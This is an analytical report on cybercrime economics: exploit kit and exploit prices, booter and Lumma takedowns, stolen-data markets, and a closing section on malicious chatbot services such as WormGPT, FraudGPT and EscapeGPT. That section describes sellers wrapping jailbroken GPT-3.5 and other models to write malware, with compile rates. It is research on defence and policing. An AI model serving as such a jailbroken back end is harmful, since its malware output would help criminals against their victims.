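When a Flash flaw was patched, Angler's developers lost one exploit and could look for another in the same program. They already knew how Flash worked, and many people in their customers' traffic still had it installed. Angler gained two new Flash exploits that month. But when a browser blocks Flash, every Flash exploit stops working against its users, including those for flaws nobody has found yet, and developers have to start again with a different target.

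Flash's share of the flaws that criminals exploited most fell well before Flash disappeared. It accounted for eight of the top ten in 2015, six in 2016 and three in 2017, according to Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company. The company attributed the change mainly to declining use of Flash, and noted that Chrome, by then used by about 60% of users, blocked Flash by default.

Adobe ended support for Flash in December 2020, and Microsoft retired the Internet Explorer 11 desktop application on most versions of Windows in 2022. About 95% of the exploits that Angler served targeted these programs, which are no longer widely used. There appears to be no count for 2025 or 2026 comparable with Unit 42's, so the size of the remaining trade is uncertain. Private kits can survive without adverts or public prices, and Trend Micro was already seeing gangs build their own in 2017. But a rental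 business on Angler's scale would need another widely installed program with a regular supply of exploitable flaws.

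## How exploit prices fall with age

By 2016 kit authors could find few new exploits, and their old ones were losing targets as people updated their software. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, measured how exploit prices change with age, using seven years of adverts from a closed Russian forum. All the exploits in his data attacked flaws that were already public. More recent adverts also list prices for zero-days, which allows a rough comparison of prices before and after a patch.

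### Seven years on a closed forum

Allodi calls the forum RuMarket to keep its real name secret. Its members sold kits such as Blackhole and Rig, and the banking malware Zeus and Citadel. He first gained access in 2011, when anyone could register, according to his later article *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018). In 2013 Russian police arrested a prominent member, and the administrators responded by expelling inactive accounts and restricting entry. Allodi does not name the member, but the date fits Paunch, Blackhole's author.

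After that, a newcomer needed either a trusted member to vouch for him or evidence of a good reputation among Russian hackers. Allodi knew nobody inside, so he spent more than six months taking part in affiliated Russian-language forums before he regained access in 2014. As a member, he could read the whole archive.

RuMarket was a better source than the chat channels that Herley and Florêncio had dismissed. Its administrators punished cheats, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has the goods. Allodi also excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or members had reported as cheats.

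He searched for CVE numbers, which identify software flaws in a public catalogue. Buyers on RuMarket often asked for these numbers so they could check a seller's claims. The search returned 194 discussion threads with about 3,000 posts, in which he found 89 exploits for 57 flaws. Twenty-two sellers had offered these exploits in 38 packages between July 2010 and April 2017. The exploits attacked Microsoft and Adobe programs and Oracle's Java.

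A search for CVE numbers misses zero-days, which don't have a number yet, but RuMarket seems to have sold few zero-days. In a separate random sample of 50 posts, Allodi found 19 adverts for at least 35 exploits. Thirty of those had a CVE number, and only one was advertised as a zero-day.

### Cheaper kits and dearer malware

Allodi divided the packages into three types. Some sellers offered an exploit by itself, and the buyer added his own malware. Others sold malware with a built-in exploit, usually one that gave the malware more control over a computer it was already running on. The third type, exploit kits, was normally rented, so Allodi calculated the price of a three-week rental, a typical length for a criminal campaign.

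| Package | Number | Lowest price | Median | Mean | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, three weeks' rent | 6 | $150 | $400 | $694 | $2,000 |
| Malware with a built-in exploit | 6 | $420 | $1,250 | $1,735 | $4,000 |
| Exploit sold separately | 26 | $100 | $3,000 | $2,973 | $8,000 |

The median kit cost about as much as Blackhole, which rented for $500 a month. But the sample doesn't include the most expensive kits, such as Neutrino, whose seller asked $7,000 a month in June 2016.

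Based on Allodi's trend lines, kit prices fell by about 24% a year over the period, while malware package prices rose by about 54% a year. Prices for separate exploits also seemed to rise, but that trend was not statistically significant. The exact rates are unreliable because there were only six kits and six malware packages, and one unusually cheap kit was left out of the calculation.

Falling kit prices also don't measure how exploits age, because a three-year-old kit can contain code from last month. Allodi found no significant relationship between a package's price and the number of exploits in it.

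Members also discussed kits for much longer. Half of the kits still attracted replies more than 500 days after the first advert, compared with about 220 days for half of the other packages. Discussion of a tenth of the kits lasted over three years. Customers had more to discuss when the seller kept updating the product. Allodi thinks this long relationship also explains why so few people sold kits despite their popularity, since a renter has to trust the seller to maintain the service and only established sellers had earned that trust.

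Exploits sold separately were usually newer than those in kits. Half of them reached RuMarket within 75 days of the flaw's disclosure, while the median for new exploits in kits was 294 days. Some exploits later moved between types of package. One for a 2015 Flash flaw appeared in three separate packages before a kit included it. Allodi suggests that kit authors waited to see which exploits were reliable. If so, many criminals first got an exploit when it was already old, as part of a cheap rental.

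### What happens when an exploit's age doubles

To estimate the effect of age, Allodi used only the 39 exploits sold in separate packages, because the price of a kit or a malware package also covers other things. If a package contained several exploits, he divided its price equally among them. He then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how price varies with age after allowing for differences in the maker of the vulnerable software and the seller of the exploit. He measured age as the number of days between the flaw's disclosure and the advert.

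In his model, price is proportional to age raised to a power:

price = *k* × age^*e*

Here *k* sets the general price level and *e* is the elasticity, roughly the percentage change in price when age rises by 1%. Doubling the age multiplies the price by 2^*e*.

For Java exploits Allodi estimated an elasticity of about −1.36. Since 2^−1.36 is about 0.39, doubling the age of a Java exploit cuts its price by 61%. For Microsoft exploits the elasticity was about −0.08, which gives a cut of about 5%. For Adobe exploits it was about +0.04, which means that the price hardly changed. For three exploits that each cost $1,000 a month after disclosure, the model gives these prices:

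| Days since disclosure | Java | Microsoft | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 60 | $390 | $945 | $1,029 |
| 120 | $152 | $894 | $1,058 |
| 240 | $60 | $845 | $1,089 |

An exploit's price falls by the same percentage each time its age doubles, so the percentage drop from one month old to two months old is the same as from one year old to two years old. In Allodi's simplest model, which treats all software alike, the price falls by about 20% with each doubling, an elasticity of −0.33.

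Without adjusting for other factors, the correlation between age and price was −0.16. A correlation at least that strong would appear about 30% of the time if the two were unrelated, so it does not confirm that age matters. The effect of age becomes clear only after the model accounts for differences between sellers and software makers, and 39 exploits is a small sample for a model that complex.

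The Java estimate is especially weak because it rests on two adverts. One offered four exploits for $100, which Allodi counted as $25 each, and the other offered a single exploit for $5,000. At least three of these five exploits had already appeared in kits, so a customer could have rented them along with several others. They may have been cheap because they were widely available, regardless of their age.

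Changes in browsers may also have lowered the price of older Java exploits. Oracle tightened Java's default security settings in January 2013, when browsers were starting to block the plugin, and the number of new Java exploits on RuMarket fell sharply after that year. A Java exploit that went on sale after these changes would therefore have been worth less, even if its own flaw had not been patched. Allodi's model includes the age of each exploit but not the date of the advert, so it cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of these changes.

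The model may understate how much the prices of Microsoft and Adobe exploits fall with age, because it compares different exploits rather than following each one over time. Sellers stop advertising exploits that nobody wants, so the old ones still on sale are those that kept their value best.

### Cheap exploits and mass attacks

A lower price can lead to more attacks, because more criminals can afford the exploit. Allodi compared the adverts he studied with the security company Symantec's records of exploits used in large-scale attacks. He included only exploits that had been on the market for at least a year, to give Symantec enough time to notice them. Symantec had detected 66 of these 78 exploits.

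Cheaper packages were more likely to contain exploits that Symantec had seen. When the price doubled, the odds of use at scale roughly halved. The average odds in this sample were 66 to 12, a probability of 85%. Halving those odds lowers the probability to 73%, so the effect on most of these exploits was moderate. When an advert had twice as many replies, the odds roughly doubled.

These results don't prove that low prices cause attacks. A reliable exploit may attract many buyers and also be included in cheap kits, in which case price and use would be related even if no criminal chose it for its price. But the flaws used in kits were clearly important. Allodi, Shim and Massacci, in *Quantitative assessment of risk reduction with cybercrime black market monitoring*, matched 126 flaws from more than 90 kits with Symantec's records of 90 million attacks. At the peak, in September 2011, these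 flaws accounted for about 40% of all recorded attacks on home computers.

An exploit's price is a poor measure of the harm it does. A zero-day that one careful buyer uses against a few targets may cost a hundred times as much as an old exploit that infects thousands of people.

### Price cuts in 2019 and 2020

Fuentes and Ding of Trend Micro followed the prices of several individual exploits for *The Rise and Imminent Fall of the N-Day Exploit Market*. They watched criminal forums from January 2019 to December 2020 and ignored adverts that looked like scams.

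Their main example is an exploit for storage devices made by Zyxel, a network equipment company. In February 2020 a seller on a Russian-language forum wanted $20,000 for it. Zyxel released a patch about two weeks later, and a different seller then offered the exploit for $10,000. In August, a forum user was willing to pay up to $2,000 for it.

Fuentes and Ding present the price of the Zyxel exploit as falling from $20,000 to $2,000 in six months, but the $20,000 was an asking price and the $2,000 was a buyer's offer. The asking price fell by half. Buyers typically offered about $2,000 for any N-day, so the offer is little evidence of what the Zyxel exploit in particular was worth.

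Two other exploits became cheaper without any new patch. Both were already N-days when first advertised. One seller offered a Windows exploit at $10,000 in December 2018 and cut the price to $5,000 by February. An exploit for the online shop software Magento fell from $10,000 to $8,000 within a month and later to $7,000. The sellers may have lowered their prices because more machines had the patch, or because they had asked for too much at first.

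The Windows exploit lost value far faster than Allodi's model predicts. At an elasticity of −0.08, an exploit's price halves only after its age has doubled about twelve times. The faster decline supports the suspicion that his Microsoft figure is too low for a typical exploit.

A few old exploits stayed expensive. In February 2019 a seller wanted $3,000 for one that used Dirty COW, a Linux flaw that had been public for more than two years. But many others were almost worthless by themselves. One Russian-language seller charged $15 each for exploits against a 2007 version of Excel, a 2013 version of Internet Explorer and older versions of Windows 10. He often bundled them, because buyers would pay more for the convenience. Another seller's $800 bundle included an exploit for a flaw from 2010.

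Subscriptions let sellers charge even more for old code. One seller charged $1,150 a month for a program that put three exploits, all for flaws from 2017 and 2018, into a Word document. The seller promised monthly updates and said that antivirus software would not detect the document. Customers were paying for the work of keeping the exploits hidden rather than for the exploits themselves.

Fuentes and Ding found fewer adverts for exploits over time, and thought that sellers were switching to selling access to company networks, so that buyers did not have to run the exploit themselves. One seller offered entry to a French bank for $1,200. Access has stayed fairly cheap. CNews' *доступ к инфраструктуре компаний на теневом рынке можно купить за 100$* (2026), which reports research by Positive Technologies, puts most prices between $100 and $10,000.

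### Why sellers don't take the bug bounty

Software companies also buy information about flaws by paying bug bounties to people who report them. AI companies now offer similar rewards for jailbreaks. Allodi compared RuMarket, where he put the median exploit price at about $2,000, with Google's programme for the Chrome browser, where most rewards were $1,000 or less.

These figures understate the gap, because a criminal can sell the same exploit to several buyers, while Google pays for a flaw only once. A seller who found five buyers at $2,000 each would make $10,000.

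Companies pay bounties for flaws they don't know about, whereas the exploits on RuMarket used flaws that were already public. A seller could not have taken an exploit for a patched flaw to Google instead. Bounties should therefore be compared with the prices of zero-days, for which buyers in Fuentes and Ding's study would pay more than $10,000.

Zero-day sellers can choose between bug bounties and criminal forums, and some criminals take bounties seriously. Fuentes and Ding saw forum members exchanging advice on how to submit reports. Others complained about slow replies, payment problems and limits on the number of submissions, and a few disappointed bounty hunters sold their exploits on the forums instead. Some self-described "private companies" wanted to buy zero-days with the kind of technical documentation that bounty programmes require, and may have planned to resell them to those programmes.

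### Old exploits on newer computers

An exploit can become cheaper and still work just as well. In *MalwareLab*, Allodi, Kotov and Massacci tested ten leaked kits, released between about 2007 and 2011, on computers running software from 2005 to 2013.

The researchers first tested whether the contents of a browser's memory affect an exploit's chance of success. They set up about 40 vulnerable combinations of software for each version of Windows XP and varied what the browser had loaded. Contrary to their expectation, every exploit either worked each time or never worked. An exploit in a kit therefore doesn't become less reliable as it ages, and only the number of vulnerable machines changes.

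For the second experiment, the researchers built virtual computers running Windows XP, Vista or 7 with random combinations of Firefox, Internet Explorer, Flash, Adobe Reader and Java. All the programs on a machine came from the same two-year period, to avoid combinations that few people would have had. They tested 30 combinations for each period. Each machine visited every kit, and a successful attack installed a harmless program that reported back to the researchers.

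The exploit kits worked about equally well on software from 2005 to 2009, and their success rate fell clearly only on software from after 2010. These years are the dates of the victim's software, so the kits could still infect people who had stopped updating years earlier, but they did not keep working for five years on people who installed updates.

The ten kits aged very differently:

- Eleonore infected about half of the machines with software from 2006 to 2008, the best result in the test, but did badly on newer ones.
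- Bleeding Life did best on software from 2009 to 2011, the period around its own release, and infected nothing newer.
- Crimepack and Shaman's Dream never reached Eleonore's peak, but were the only kits that still worked on software from 2010 to 2012.
- Six others, including Mpack, had identical results throughout. Their authors had probably copied the exploits from one another, or sold the same product under several names.

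A buyer could not have guessed these differences from a kit's release date. Shaman's Dream was about two years older than Eleonore but infected up to twice as many machines running software from 2008 to 2012.

The test gave old and new computers equal weight, although old ones become rarer every year, so its results don't measure how many people a kit would have infected in practice. Allodi and colleagues also left out Chrome. With real traffic, the decline would probably have been faster.

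### Zero-days and patched exploits since 2023

In more recent adverts, zero-days cost far more than exploits for patched flaws. *Dark Deals*, Pavlovskaia's analysis for Kaspersky, covers about 550 exploits from 2023 and 2024. For local privilege escalation, which gives an attacker fuller control of a computer they can already use, zero-days cost between $60,000 and $250,000. One-days, which exploit recently patched flaws, cost between $500 and $10,000.

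Two 2026 adverts for Windows exploits fit these ranges. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Windows 0day exploit* (2026) records an asking price of $160,000 in March for a privilege-escalation exploit that supposedly worked on fully updated systems. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1‑day exploit for Windows (CVE‑2026‑40369)* (2026) records an asking price of $10,000 in June for an exploit of the same general type that used a known flaw. Free code for that flaw was already public, but the seller promised his version was more reliable.

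These were different exploits, and age is only one reason their prices differ. Pavlovskaia also lists the importance of the target, the seller's reputation and the number of copies for sale. A buyer who wants to be the only one with an exploit pays more. The threat intelligence company KELA found an advert in which a seller asked for $50,000 a copy for a Windows zero-day, without offering exclusivity.

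Zero-days can also become cheaper before they are patched. Pavlovskaia describes a member of the Mallox ransomware group who offered a Microsoft Office exploit for $100,000, then lowered the price to $75,000 after a month without a buyer. Some other sellers closed deals in less than six hours, according to *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026). That article describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of zero-day adverts from January to October 2026.

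One exception to the low prices of exploits for patched flaws appears in Neowin's *Hackers are selling a Windows exploit for $220,000 on the dark web*, which describes an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in its February updates. Neowin suggests that the seller was counting on companies that had not yet installed the updates. There is no evidence that anyone paid the asking price.

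Most zero-days on the market may never get an identifiable patch date. In BI.ZONE's study, 77% of the flaws for sale never received a public description, according to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026). Some of these flaws may still be secret, and others may never have existed. Sellers of fake exploits can ask any price, so average asking prices for zero-days probably overstate what buyers pay.

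### How much of the fall comes from the patch

As a rough calculation, if the two Windows adverts from 2026 had been for the same exploit, the patch would have cut its price from $160,000 to $10,000, a factor of 16. A slow decline afterwards to $500, the bottom of Pavlovskaia's range, would cut it by a further factor of 20. The patch would then account for 94% of the total loss in dollars, but slightly less than half of the fall in proportional terms.

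The price of the Zyxel exploit fell by only half after the patch, so the first drop can be much smaller. The exploit targeted a less common storage device, and many owners of storage devices probably update them late or never.

If an exploit's price falls suddenly when a patch comes out, installed updates cannot explain most of the fall, because nearly every computer is still vulnerable that day. Buyers know that a patched exploit will work on fewer computers as updates are installed, whereas they can hope to use a zero-day until somebody notices it. The most valuable targets may also update first.

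Competition also lowers the price. Anthropic explains that attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find exactly what changed, then write their own exploit. The patch therefore reveals the first seller's secret. RuMarket's administrators blocked a seller who wanted $3,000 for a Windows exploit because they expected the code to be public within a day or so.

Exploit prices don't fall to zero because users are slow to install patches. The average organisation took about 50 days to patch a critical flaw, according to figures that Fuentes and Ding cite. More than 650,000 devices were still vulnerable to the WannaCry ransomware in June 2021, four years after Microsoft released a patch. Allodi cites research that found attackers used some exploits at scale for two or three years before replacing them.

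If everyone installed a patch on the day it was released, the exploit would immediately become worthless. The $10,000 price in the June advert therefore depends entirely on people who had not updated.

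## Booter seizures: what police action does to a rented attack service

The Blackhole and Lurk arrests each ended a leading exploit kit, but nobody could say exactly how far attacks fell as a result. Much better figures exist for booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which send a target so much traffic that it stops responding. Subscriptions typically cost $10 to $20 a month and require no technical skill. Customers use booters to knock opponents out of online games, and teenagers have used them to disrupt online exams at their schools.

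### How researchers count booter attacks

Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers, forging the victim's address as the return address so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers run decoy servers, known as honeypots, that record the victim's address when a booter uses them but don't pass on the flood. About three quarters of booters also display a running total of their attacks to attract customers. Researchers had no comparable data for exploit kits.

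Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used both kinds of data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre to test how police action affects the trade. They modelled the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019. The model predicts each week's attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, and an extra term measures how far attacks fell below that prediction after an event. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, that term was −0.393, which means there were about 32% fewer attacks than predicted (*e*^−0.393 ≈ 0.68).

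Five events coincided with significant drops:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Fall × duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| Webstresser seizure and arrests, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| Sentencing in the Mirai botnet case, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
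| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

A figure of 3.2 in the last column means that the drop amounted to about as many attacks as the model would otherwise predict for 3.2 weeks.

Collier and colleagues call the December 2018 action the most effective by some margin, but on this measure the HackForums closure removed more attacks. HackForums was a large forum where customers found and compared booters. Its owner closed the booter section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Those 13 weeks also include an international operation in December 2016 in which police arrested 34 people, mostly young booter users, so the closure may not have caused the whole reduction.

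Court cases had no consistent effect. The largest fall in attacks followed the sentencing in the Mirai case, but the effect varied widely between countries, and other events may have disrupted booters at the same time. The arrest of vDOS's alleged operators in September 2016 produced no significant drop of its own, although the service had reportedly earned them more than $600,000 in two years.

The researchers first looked for periods when attacks fell below the prediction, then matched those periods with events. There were about a dozen police actions and court cases in under three years, so one could easily fall near a dip by chance. The differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser action, attacks fell significantly in the United States, Germany, France and Poland, but not in Russia, where booter users had less reason to fear arrest. The booters' own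 counters and the honeypots also recorded large drops at the same times.

### Customers moved to the largest survivor

Webstresser was among the largest booters still running when police seized its domain and arrested its alleged administrators. Some smaller booters closed too, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks. But the market recovered within weeks, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation.

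The FBI's December 2018 action changed the structure of the market more. It closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the trade as it recovered. Smaller booters also gained some customers, though a rush of new users can overwhelm a small service. The attack counts that booters report started growing again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

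Another booter had prepared for a seizure. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) describes a replacement domain that somebody had registered in June 2018 and left unused. Three days after the FBI seized the old domain, the new one was among the million most popular on the web. Customers could log in there with their old accounts.

### Police adverts on Google

Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reach potential customers before they bought anything. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it paid for Google adverts that appeared when young people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks are illegal.

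Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, with both indexed to 100 in June 2016. During 2017, the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. During the advertising campaign, the American slope rose to 6.8, while the British slope fell to −0.1, which means attacks on Britain stopped growing. The upward trend in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended.

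This comparison relies on a single country and assumes that booter customers mostly attack people in their own country, which is plausible for gamers. The campaign also began within days of the sentencing of a British teenager in the vDOS case, but the sentencing alone probably cannot explain six months without growth, since the drop linked to it lasted only three weeks.

Attacks levelled off instead of falling, which suggests that the adverts deterred new customers more than existing ones. Many users believed booters were legal or that police would ignore them, and a warning could correct that belief before a first purchase. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Police elsewhere in Europe later copied it, with mixed short-term results.

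### The seizures of 2022 and 2023

In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. American and British police also arrested seven people. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 hit 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in the first. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results using four sets of attack records from July 2021 to June 2023. Some of the researchers had helped the police test and rank the targets, which allowed them to log visits to the seized sites.

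They report that the first wave of seizures cut attacks by 20% to 40% for at most about six weeks. Their model gives the following changes from the number of attacks expected at that time of year. The last column covers Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

| Data | December 2022 wave | May 2023 wave | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −39% | +27%, not significant | −37% |
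| AmpPot honeypots | −43% | −33%, not significant | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout customers' alerts, UDP attacks | −16% | +3%, not significant | −18% |
| Booters' own counters | −13% | 0%, not significant | −9%, not significant |

Reflected attacks use the internet protocol UDP. Netscout, a network monitoring company, also recorded attacks that use another protocol, TCP, and these did not fall significantly. The first wave therefore seems to have affected booters in particular, not denial-of-service attacks in general.

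Some of the fall in attacks may have been unrelated to the police action. In two of the four datasets, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, without any seizures. Police choose December because they expect holiday gaming to bring more attacks, but declines around Christmas are also common. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures mattered, because attacks fell significantly in all four datasets only at Christmas 2022. They treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the seizures' effect.

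The second wave reduced attacks much less than the first. The honeypot counts vary too much to rule out a substantial fall, but Netscout's data and the booters' counters are steadier, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude a fall of more than about 10%. Comparing the two waves is not a fair test of whether repetition weakens seizures, because the second hit fewer than a quarter as many booters, and most of those had already shown that they could recover from a seizure.

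### Why attacks recovered when the old sites did not

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept almost the same name but changed the ending, for example from .com to .net. All 11 booters in the second wave returned, half of them within 42 hours. Their operators waited longer before acting but rebuilt faster, with the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site falling from eight hours to two. They also relied less on American companies, which had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first wave but 69% in the second.

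Booters that returned under new domains received 80% to 90% fewer visits than their original sites had before the seizures. Most visitors to the seized sites had looked at only one of them, so many may not have known where else to go. A major directory of booters had closed after the first wave, and Google removed many booters from its search results. Some customers didn't notice the seizure, and months later one account was still automatically ordering three-hour attacks from a booter that no longer existed.

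Yet total attacks recovered within weeks. New small booters appeared, and some users may have switched to other services or methods. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Unlike the survivor in 2018, they did not absorb the closed booters' customers, and they stayed about the same size. A seizure can therefore ruin individual sellers without doing lasting damage to the market.

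The police also tried to make customers distrust the sellers. Before the first wave, the National Crime Agency set up fake booters that let people register and then showed them a warning. According to *Taking Down Booters*, an article on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the aim was to make customers fear that the next booter they tried might belong to the police. The fake sites received about 7,000 visits in two months, but most of the interest faded within a week.

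Vu and colleagues found signs of a slower change in attitudes. Compared with five years earlier, forum users talked more about the risk of arrest and less about booters being legal. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 a week over two months. Some operators also left the trade, including one who put his source code up for sale and another who advertised for work as a programmer. Several booters had closed voluntarily in the weeks before the first wave, so it is hard to tell how many of the 23 that never returned would have closed anyway.

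In April 2026, an operation by police from more than 20 countries seized over 50 domains and identified about 75,000 users, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. In September, American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which advertised itself as the longest-running service of its kind. It had lost a domain in 2022 but kept operating for almost four years afterward.

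### Lumma recovered even faster

Lumma, a more sophisticated product than a booter, is malware that steals passwords, bank details and cryptocurrency wallets. Its developer rents it to other criminals. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) reports three price levels between $250 and $1,000, and a price of $20,000 for the full source code. The developer, who works from Russia and calls himself Shamel, said in 2023 that he had about 400 active clients.

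In May 2025, Microsoft obtained a court order and, with its partners, seized or blocked about 2,300 domains used by the Lumma malware. The U.S. Department of Justice took over Lumma's central control system. Microsoft had found more than 394,000 infected Windows computers in the preceding two months, and the operation cut their connection to the criminals.

According to the developer, quoted in Trend Micro's *Back to Business*, investigators also broke into his main server and twice erased its disks, including the backups. They replaced the customer login page with a copy that collected visitors' internet addresses. But they could not seize the server, and he soon claimed to have restored access.

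Trend Micro saw only a slight dip in May in the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted, and the number returned to its usual level during June and July. Lumma's operators moved many domains from the American company Cloudflare to hosts in Russia and began selling through more discreet channels. Recorded Future (2025) found no sign that customers were abandoning Lumma.

Trend Micro's figures count attempted infections, so they may understate the damage, because the criminals also lost contact with computers they had already infected and had to find new victims. Still, Lumma kept its customers far better than the returning booters did. Customers buy from a booter through its domain, and those who can't find the new address buy elsewhere. Most of Lumma's domains connected infected computers to its servers, while customers could reach the developer through Telegram and forums.

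More skilled sellers therefore also recover quickly, and may even have an advantage. Another password stealer, StealC, came back after police and Microsoft dismantled its servers in June 2026. European police had to take down more than 100 of its servers in November (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). They announced no arrests.

Lumma's more serious trouble may have come in autumn 2025, when somebody published the identities of its alleged core members. Trend Micro reported a significant upheaval among password stealers afterwards. The product may still have survived, since ReversingLabs' *Infostealers highlight malware-as-a-service trend* describes a newer program, RemusStealer, as a potential variant of Lumma.

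### Shorter lives for stolen-data markets

If takedowns do lasting damage, newer criminal markets should close sooner than older ones did. In *SoK*, a review of research on markets for stolen data, Marjanov and Hutchings found opening and closing dates for 29 closed markets. These markets lasted four years on average, and the newer ones tended to have shorter lives. The correlation between opening date and lifetime was −0.38, so opening date accounts for about 14% of the variation in lifetime.

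The sampling method alone could produce much of this correlation. The researchers checked which markets were still online in June 2024. A market that opened in 2021 and had closed by then must have lasted less than three and a half years, while one that opened in 2005 could have lasted 19. The newer closed markets would therefore look short-lived even if the risk of closing had never changed. Comparing how many markets from each period survived their first two years would avoid this problem.

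Marjanov and Hutchings also don't separate police action from other causes of closure, such as owners who disappear with their customers' money. Even a real decline in lifespans would not necessarily mean less trade, because some sellers now work on several platforms and can keep selling when one closes.

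## WormGPT and the first malicious chatbot services, 2023 to 2025

WormGPT, the first malicious chatbot to become widely known, went on sale in June 2023. It closed about six weeks later, after a journalist identified its seller, with no reported arrest or seizure. Other sellers then reused the name for chatbots that ran on different models.

### Six weeks on sale

A member of HackForums who called himself "Last" announced in March 2023 that he was developing an unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. He began selling access on 28 June and advertised it on the Russian-language forum Exploit two weeks later. Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* lists his prices as €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation.

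Last said that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021 for anyone to download. According to LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT*, he had trained it further on material about malware. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model advertised on HackForums. But GPT-J was already outdated, and LevelBlue reworded the requests in WormGPT's adverts and got much the same results from ChatGPT.

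On 21 July a customer published the address of the interface to WormGPT's model. The interface had no password, so anyone could use WormGPT for free. A second Telegram channel was selling WormGPT for $90 a month. Outpost24 suspects that the channel belonged to the developer, "Darkstux", and that Last may have sold him the project. The channel gained over 5,000 subscribers within days, according to SOCRadar, but most can't have been customers. Last put the number of paying customers at about 200 in early August.

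He gave that figure to Krebs on Security (2023), which identified him on 8 August as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said he had begun blocking some topics, including ransomware and financial crime, and was trying to block fraudulent business emails. WormGPT was therefore refusing some requests from customers who had paid for it to avoid ChatGPT's refusals. On the forums, though, he was still promising malware that antivirus programs would miss.

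Last stopped selling WormGPT on the day of the article or the day after, and blamed media attention. Some buyers lost yearly or lifetime licences. In his farewell message, he admitted that anyone could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

### FraudGPT and the other imitators

FraudGPT appeared on 22 July, while WormGPT was still on sale. Its seller, "CanadianKingpin12", had sold fraud services since at least 2019 and described himself as only a reseller of the chatbot. Within days he was also advertising DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT. In the first FraudGPT adverts, he claimed more than 3,000 successful users. LevelBlue found FraudGPT listed under the same seller's name on different sites, at prices from $90 to $200 a month.

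Sancho and Ciancaglini found promotional videos but no proof that any of the four products worked. They argued that even a dedicated team would need months to develop one custom model, and doubted that anyone had built four. Their best guess was that the products sent customers' questions, along with a jailbreak, to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts. For unknown reasons, CanadianKingpin12 started deleting his adverts on 3 August, five days before Krebs's article.

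On 9 August, after WormGPT closed, a seller advertised Evil-GPT as an alternative for $10. A forum user who had tried the program said it needed an OpenAI key, so it was probably just a wrapper for OpenAI's models.

### How Lin and colleagues found the services

Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, posted between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious chatbots, and these covered 14 products. The earliest advert, for CodeGPT, dates from 12 April 2023. The number of listings rose from two to 12 in July and August, so Krebs's article does not seem to have discouraged other sellers.

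The other 198 of the study's 212 "services" were free. They came from Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate platforms where users can build a chatbot by adding their own instructions to an existing model. The researchers found 571 suspicious chatbots through searches and an automatic filter, then tested them with malicious requests taken from sellers' adverts. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three replies to a request was usable. About two thirds of the 571 failed even this test.

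The team obtained nine of the paid products, two as free samples and seven by buying them. It then identified the back ends in several ways:

- Evil-GPT and WolfGPT came as source code, which named the OpenAI models they used.
- BadGPT's network traffic revealed that it ran on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.
- XXXGPT had a page on Poe that listed GPT-3.5 as its model.
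- DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT left only clues. For these, the researchers trained a classifier on 15,114 replies from six candidate models, so that it could recognise each model's style. It was right about 87% of the time in tests, and its answers matched the clues.

The classifier could choose only among those six candidates, so it would have misidentified any other model. Its agreement with the clues makes such an error unlikely here. EscapeGPT was presented as an uncensored model, but was a jailbroken GPT-3.5.

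OpenAI made four of the eight models behind the paid and free chatbots, and Anthropic made two. The other two were downloadable uncensored models, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored.

### Prices and performance

The table shows the nine products the researchers obtained. The fourth column gives the share of replies to malware requests that contained code that would compile, meaning a computer could turn it into a working program.

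| Product | Price | Back end | Code compiled | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | Website closed |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% | Model retired |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% | Model retired |
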